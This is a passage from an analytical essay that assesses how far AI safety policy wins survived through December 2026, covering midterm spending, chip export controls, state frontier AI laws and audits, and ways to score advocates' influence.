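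By late 2025, assessments of the AI safety movement contradicted one another. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reproduces part of an article by the journalist Garrison Lovely, who had interviewed 20 people working on AI safety and governance. Lovely wrote that the movement had helped shape policy under Biden but that the previous six months had put it "on the back foot". The disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5 had encouraged officials such as Sacks to declare the movement's warnings wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, told Lovely that AI policy seemed to be getting worse. However, a news article from the same months, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, said the movement appeared to be gaining "real momentum heading into 2026".

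During those six months the EU's duties began and Newsom signed SB 53, which raised the level from 6 to 9, with another 4 points on the way. Lovely knew about both events. His interviewees worried that this progress had become vulnerable. That was a reasonable forecast about the surviving level, since Trump was preparing to attack state laws, but so far it has proved too pessimistic.

The verdicts after the November 2026 midterm elections are mostly about candidates. Public First, a political funding group backed largely by Anthropic and its staff, supported 17 congressional candidates, of whom 10 were elected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its rival Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, supported 48, of whom 41 were elected. By a simple count the industry's side won easily, 85% to 59%, but many of its candidates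 had safe seats. Gage (2026) found in *The AI factions* that Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Choosing between these two counts means choosing whether to weight all races equally.

Neither count isolates the effect of the money. Gage warns that populist AI groups' losing targets were mostly Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Likewise, Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost. The group also spent $15 million on Alex Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act, who lost his primary in June. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* called the midterms a success for advocates of regulation but said it was unclear how strongly AI had affected the congressional results.

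Voters had also heard far more about data centres than about losing control of AI. The number of Democratic election advertisements mentioning data centres rose from none between 2020 and 2024 to 659 in the 2026 cycle, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026). Campaigning for local limits on construction is a different cause from AI safety, even if those limits slow the same companies.

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judged strong AI legislation "much more likely" after the election but denied that it had been an AI election. This amounts to predicting that the announcement total will rise, though none of the four scores changed on election day.

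Other signs of revival are even less connected to policy. Robinson told AFP that effective altruism was "on an up right now" after several difficult years, and pointed to attendance at a conference in New York. Zvi relayed a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development. Such evidence may well predict future measures, but there was also plenty of it in the spring of 2023, when it led to a petition that no government acted on.

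The best argument against relying on announcements is that a count of them leaves out what happens to each policy afterwards. Leicht, who wants the movement to succeed, complained in *The Flood* in July 2026 that American executive orders on AI were "announced, delayed, inverted and then ignored".

### The chip export controls

The list would change more if it included an older measure, the restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China that the United States imposed in October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed. These controls are legally binding and limit the computing power available to some developers of frontier models.

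The controls are a doubtful AI safety win, because they are usually justified as a way to maintain America's lead over China. Some advocates want them now. In December 2026, Wiblin argued in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that stronger controls would help the US negotiate an AI treaty with China, and he thought majorities in both parties would vote for them. But support four years later does not show that anyone in AI safety asked for the original rule, so the main count leaves the controls out.

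Their later history is also hard to score. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. This was a large formal loosening, but its effect on China's chip supply was much smaller, at least through May.

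Meanwhile Chinese companies had found ways around the controls. They could rent computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, because the rules covered physical exports. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. A former OpenAI researcher claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese developers had built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China.

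The administration tightened the controls in November 2026, after a scandal over Huang's ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. A rule issued on 16 November makes overseas data centres identify their end users if they serve companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran. It also adds licence requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) says the rule took effect immediately, but Singh gives the date as 19 November. A week after issuing the rule, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist. By then, members of Congress were trying to add further restrictions to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips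 to China.

To test the list, suppose the controls do count, with a weight of 4. Give them full credit from 7 October 2022 until the end of 2025, ignoring any revisions in between, and half credit since. The November rule came too late to affect the sums much. The four scores change as follows:

| | Without chip controls | With chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement total | 29 | 33 |
| Peak level | 13.5 | 15.5 |
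| Surviving level | 13.5 | 15.5 |
| Policy-years | 29.6 | 44.3 |

The first three scores rise by 14–15%. Policy-years rise by half, because the controls are the oldest measure and have one of the highest weights. They would contribute more than twice as many policy-years as the UK institute, now the largest item.

Counting the controls would also mean that advocates had something to lose when FTX collapsed. But the controls stayed in force, and the level rose from 4 to 12.5 by the time of the OpenAI crisis, so counting them doesn't support the claim that influence fell after the first shock.

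The comparison between presidents is more sensitive to how the controls are scored. If they get half credit from the end of 2025, the average level is 12.8 between the OpenAI crisis and Trump's return and about 13 afterwards, so most of the gain since January 2025 disappears. If the H200 decision counts as the end of the controls, the later average drops to 12.0, which makes the period under Trump the weaker one.

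## Whether survival shows influence

Whether AI safety did better or worse after Trump's return can depend on how one scores a single decision about chip sales. More careful calculation won't settle which score is right, because each is based on a different idea of influence.

### The case for each score

The argument for judging influence by how much policy survives is that, if the aim is to reduce severe risks, a policy has to be in force to do so, apart from any habits it leaves behind. For example, a reporting duty that ended in January 2025 gives the government no information about the models companies are training now.

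Checking whether a measure survives also filters out some symbolic gestures. Politicians get most of the credit for a measure on the day they announce it. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik and the historian Julian Zelizer argue that Congress often passes symbolic laws, which let members support a popular cause without facing the burdens of real reform. They also describe a victory that anyone counting announcements would have badly misjudged. In 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly for the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, which gave older Americans prescription drug coverage. Opponents falsely claimed that every older person would have to pay the top premium of $800. Public support collapsed, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

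But a symbolic statute may also last for decades, because it burdens nobody enough to make repeal worthwhile. Checking whether policies survive therefore helps identify symbolic ones only if officials drop them.

The case for measuring influence by the peak level is that it shows what advocates could obtain from the government in office, and they don't choose the next one. Biden's White House adopted a binding reporting duty in 2023, and the election a year later could not change how much influence advocates had at the time.

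A short-lived measure can also leave staff, methods and templates for later laws. According to MarketWatch, 1980s laws on tradable pollution permits created a community of experts in government and became the basis for later proposals to cap and trade carbon emissions. This example shows that a policy can leave expertise behind, but not that a revoked policy will do so.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order did reappear in SB 1047 and SB 53, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the federal FRONTIER Act uses it too. The threshold is still in use almost two years after the order was revoked. This is modest evidence of influence, since legislators could have picked another number, and the duty attached to the threshold has changed.

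The weakness of the peak level is that advocates who lost every measure they had won would keep their score.

The announcement total is useful mainly because it is available immediately and requires no judgement about whether a measure still works. It shows whether advocates can get their issues onto a government's agenda. Policy-years come closest to capturing how much protection the measures provided, but they count a quiet year the same as a dangerous one.

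### Five other explanations for survival

A measure may last because advocates had influence, but there are at least five other possible reasons.

A policy's survival depends partly on its legal form. Trump could revoke Biden's AI order on his own, but no one person can repeal SB 53. Even if advocates had influenced Biden and Newsom equally, the order would still have been easier to undo. Legal form doesn't explain everything, though, since the British and American AI testing institutes both still exist without a statute behind them. Advocates also have some say over the form. The groups behind SB 53 used their influence to trade strength for durability, accepting a weaker text to get a law.

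Elections can also save a measure. On 19 November 2026, sixteen days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Trahan published her plan to let stricter state AI laws stand. The three frontier laws had not changed, but their prospects had improved. But they had already survived under Republican majorities, when both 2025 attempts to get preemption through Congress failed, so the election explains the laws' prospects better than it explains their survival so far.

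A law may survive because it is too weak for anyone to bother repealing. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act lost its audit requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. That left companies with less to fight. But Illinois kept its audits despite opposition from the White House and what the same article calls a "fierce tech lobby". Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois law, which could mean either that it requires little of them or that they want their competitors to follow the same rules.

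Groups with other aims may keep a measure alive. The American testing centre survived largely because Trump's officials could use it for national security and for competition with China. This doesn't rule out influence by advocates, since finding allies is a normal way to exercise it. A better test of their influence is whether the parts their allies didn't need also survived. The centre continued testing for cyber and biological risks, but its remit no longer covered loss of control, and public reporting shrank. The parts AI safety advocates wanted most fared worst, which suggests that other people's interests kept the centre open.

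Industry's wish for uniform rules is equally unreliable as protection for state AI safety laws, because it can lead companies to accept a copy of California's law in Illinois and then ask Congress to replace both with a single federal law.

The last explanation is that too little time has passed. Illinois's audits start in 2028, so nobody has yet had to pay for one under the law. According to research by Berry, Burden and Howell that Patashnik and Zelizer cite, a federal spending programme has about a 1% chance of ending in each of its first ten years. An average programme therefore has about a 97% chance of surviving for three years. Even if advocates made a similar programme certain to survive, it would be only 1.03 times as likely as an average one to last three years, so its survival would be almost no evidence that they had helped.

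Survival is stronger evidence of influence when a measure was in real danger. Only 44% of Biden's executive orders survived Trump's first six weeks, so an order whose defenders were certain to save it would have been about 2.3 times as likely to survive as the average one.

The best reply to the objection that too little time has passed is that state AI laws have faced more serious threats than an ordinary spending programme. Surviving several attacks in a short time can show more than surviving a long, quiet period. But most of those attacks targeted state AI laws in general rather than the three frontier laws.

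### Creating a measure and defending it

Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020) describes a decade of research that found repealing a law to be fundamentally different from passing one. Political scientists had once tended to treat the two as much the same. Laws often pass when the media and activists draw attention to a new problem. Once a law exists, it is hard to reverse, and groups that benefit from it organise to protect it.

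Advocates can therefore be good at creating measures and bad at defending them, or the reverse. The two claims need different evidence:

| | Evidence that advocates created a measure | Evidence that advocates defended it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | They proposed the measure or its wording before officials did | An opponent had both the power and a plan to end it |
| At the decision | Drafts, votes or officials' accounts show that they changed the result | A decision-maker changed position after they acted, for reasons connected to their campaign |
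| In comparison | Similar governments without a campaign adopted nothing | Similar measures without defenders ended |

SB 53 does well in the first column because AI safety groups sponsored it. There is much weaker evidence that anyone in AI safety defended it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how EPIC has contested every federal attempt since December 2025 to override state AI laws. But EPIC is a privacy group, and those attempts had little legal force of their own.

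ARI campaigns on AI safety, but Trahan revised her bill after both the election and ARI's advertisements against preemption, so either could explain the change. A draft of her new clause from before 3 November would strengthen ARI's claim, as would an account from her staff of why she made the change.

### Laws that create their own defenders

Policy feedback is the effect of an existing policy on later politics. Social Security is the standard American example. It gave older people money and a reason to take part in politics, and they became the country's most politically active age group. Politicians who might want to cut the programme would now face their opposition.

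In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik examines reforms in areas such as taxes, farm subsidies, airlines and government procurement, and argues that lasting reforms break up the old arrangement of interests around a policy. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, explains that Patashnik's book is about reforms made for the general public without the support of powerful groups, and often against powerful opponents. AI safety laws belong in this category because everyone benefits if they prevent a catastrophe, while a few large companies bear the costs.

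When a law gives each person only a small stake, the public seldom organises to defend it. Patashnik and Zelizer identify two ways to make up for this. One is to change institutions, as Congress did in 1978 when it deregulated the airlines and arranged to abolish the agency that had shielded them from competition. The other is to provide income to businesses that carry out the policy, which gives them a reason to protect it.

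For frontier AI, the obvious candidates are the auditors Illinois will require. But Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) point out in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that their profession doesn't exist yet.

California has started to create one. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors but don't require any company to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains how they work. A state agency will open a register of auditors in 2027, and from 2029 only registered auditors may check whether AI systems comply with California law. Auditors can also seek a higher, voluntary credential. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, a court may consider that the company had an audit under SB 813.

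California's laws offer auditors a credential, and Illinois's law will bring them customers, so auditors could become a profession with an interest in keeping both states' laws. The list of twelve wins leaves out the California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, because they place no duty on developers. Adding them would raise the announcement total but not yet the surviving level, because the systems they set up are not operating.

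Some defenders of audits predate any law requiring them. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to campaign for outside audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, and that business customers and insurers could create demand for audits even without a law. AVERI may help defend the Illinois law, but that law can't have led to AVERI's creation because it was signed six months after the launch.

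Auditors would also have more reason to keep audits in place than to keep them strict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to have deep access to private information, which they would use to verify developers' claims and evaluate developers' systems against outside standards. Illinois's audits mainly check compliance, which is much less demanding, and a firm paid by AI developers might be happy to keep them that way. Keith reports that Fiefia, the Utah legislator, told the December panel his state was looking for ways to prevent such conflicts of interest.

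Compliance staff are a weaker source of support for a state's law. Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider combining their Illinois compliance programme with those for California and New York. Once a company has paid for such a programme, repeal saves it less money. But its compliance staff could just as easily administer a single federal standard, so they have little reason to defend a particular state's law.

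State officials have been more active. Pritzker asked the new Congress not to override state laws, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. On 22 November the National Governors Association also urged Congress to preserve state authority, in recommendations backed by governors of both parties. Yet PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the governors want Washington to oversee risks of national and international scope, which would presumably include AI catastrophes. Fiefia takes roughly the same position. Even Didech, who had introduced an earlier audit bill in Illinois, would prefer strong federal rules on catastrophic risk to 50 different state laws. These officials may defend state AI laws in general while giving up those on frontier AI.

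As of December 2026, no frontier AI law has clearly created a group that then defended it. This may just be because too little time has passed, but such feedback is never guaranteed. Jacobs and Mettler argue in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics* that partisanship can offset it, and Freitas-Groff saw no sign of it in the referendums he studied.

Delayed benefits make it harder for a policy to keep support. Social Security began collecting taxes in 1937 but was not due to pay retirement benefits until 1942, and it lost support to a rival programme that paid out immediately. In 1939 Congress moved the first payments forward to 1940 and made them more generous.

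California may be attempting a similar fix. On 18 September Newsom ordered a state agency to consult experts on possible additions to the state's AI rules, including one that would extend incident reporting to loss of control. That could close the gap that the attack on Hugging Face exposed. The recommendations were due by 16 November, but changing SB 53's definition would require new legislation.

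### How the time horizon changes the ranking

All four scores leave out when the danger comes. If the decisive years for AI safety are near, a strong policy that lasts three years may matter more than a weak one that lasts thirty.

Suppose measure A provides three points of protection a year for three years, and measure B provides one point a year for thirty years. Both start today. Their value depends on how many years matter:

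| Years that matter | Measure A | Measure B | Better measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 3 | A |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | Tie |
| 30 | 9 | 30 | B |

Nobody knows the right horizon, so using probabilities is more realistic. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that the decisive period ends, because either people have solved the problem or the catastrophe has happened. With a 10% chance each year, A is worth 8.1 expected points and B is worth 9.6. With a 20% chance, A is worth 7.3 and B is worth 5.0. The ranking changes at a yearly chance of about 12%.

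Some people in the field expect a very short horizon. According to CBS News, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI warned in September that AI companies are building something that could threaten human existence by the end of the decade. On that view, only about four years matter, and A is worth more than twice as much as B.

However, a short horizon doesn't automatically favour measures like Biden's order. If the decisive years are 2027 to 2029, the order ended too early to contribute directly, while SB 53 could cover all three years. The audits that legislators removed from SB 53 would have started in 2030, too late to help.

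The same reasoning applies to temporary losses. Fiefia argued against overriding state laws for three years, telling the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If those three years are the decisive ones, temporary preemption does as much damage as permanent preemption.

### A procedure for judging the record

A fair judgement needs rules that nobody can adjust after seeing the result:

1. Fix the list of measures, the weights and the date in advance. Biden's order and SB 53 can change places within months, so anyone free to choose the date can choose the winner. A good date would be 20 January 2030, a year after the next presidential term begins, when Illinois's audit requirement will have been in force for two years. People who expect the decisive years to come sooner should add an earlier date, such as the end of 2027, and accept that it will test fewer measures.
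2. Compare similar instruments. Biden's AI order belongs with his other executive orders, SB 53 with other state laws that regulate a few large companies, and Anthropic's promise to pause with other companies' safety policies.
3. Start from the base rate. If state laws ended as rarely as federal spending programmes, three of them would suffer about 0.09 endings between them in three years. The survival of all three would therefore be no surprise. The rate also needs adjusting for the politics of each law. Patashnik and Zelizer cite a finding that federal laws passed over more opposition are more likely to be amended later, so the lack of any opposing vote in the Illinois House is already a reason to expect that state's law to last.
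4. Report formal and functional survival separately. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks, but Congress later filled the tax code with new ones. Someone checking only whether the act had been repealed would have missed most of what happened to it.
5. For each measure, list the serious attempts to end it and find out who stopped them. Give advocates credit for defending it only where their actions plausibly changed the result. If nobody tried to end a measure, record that it survived and leave the question of influence open.
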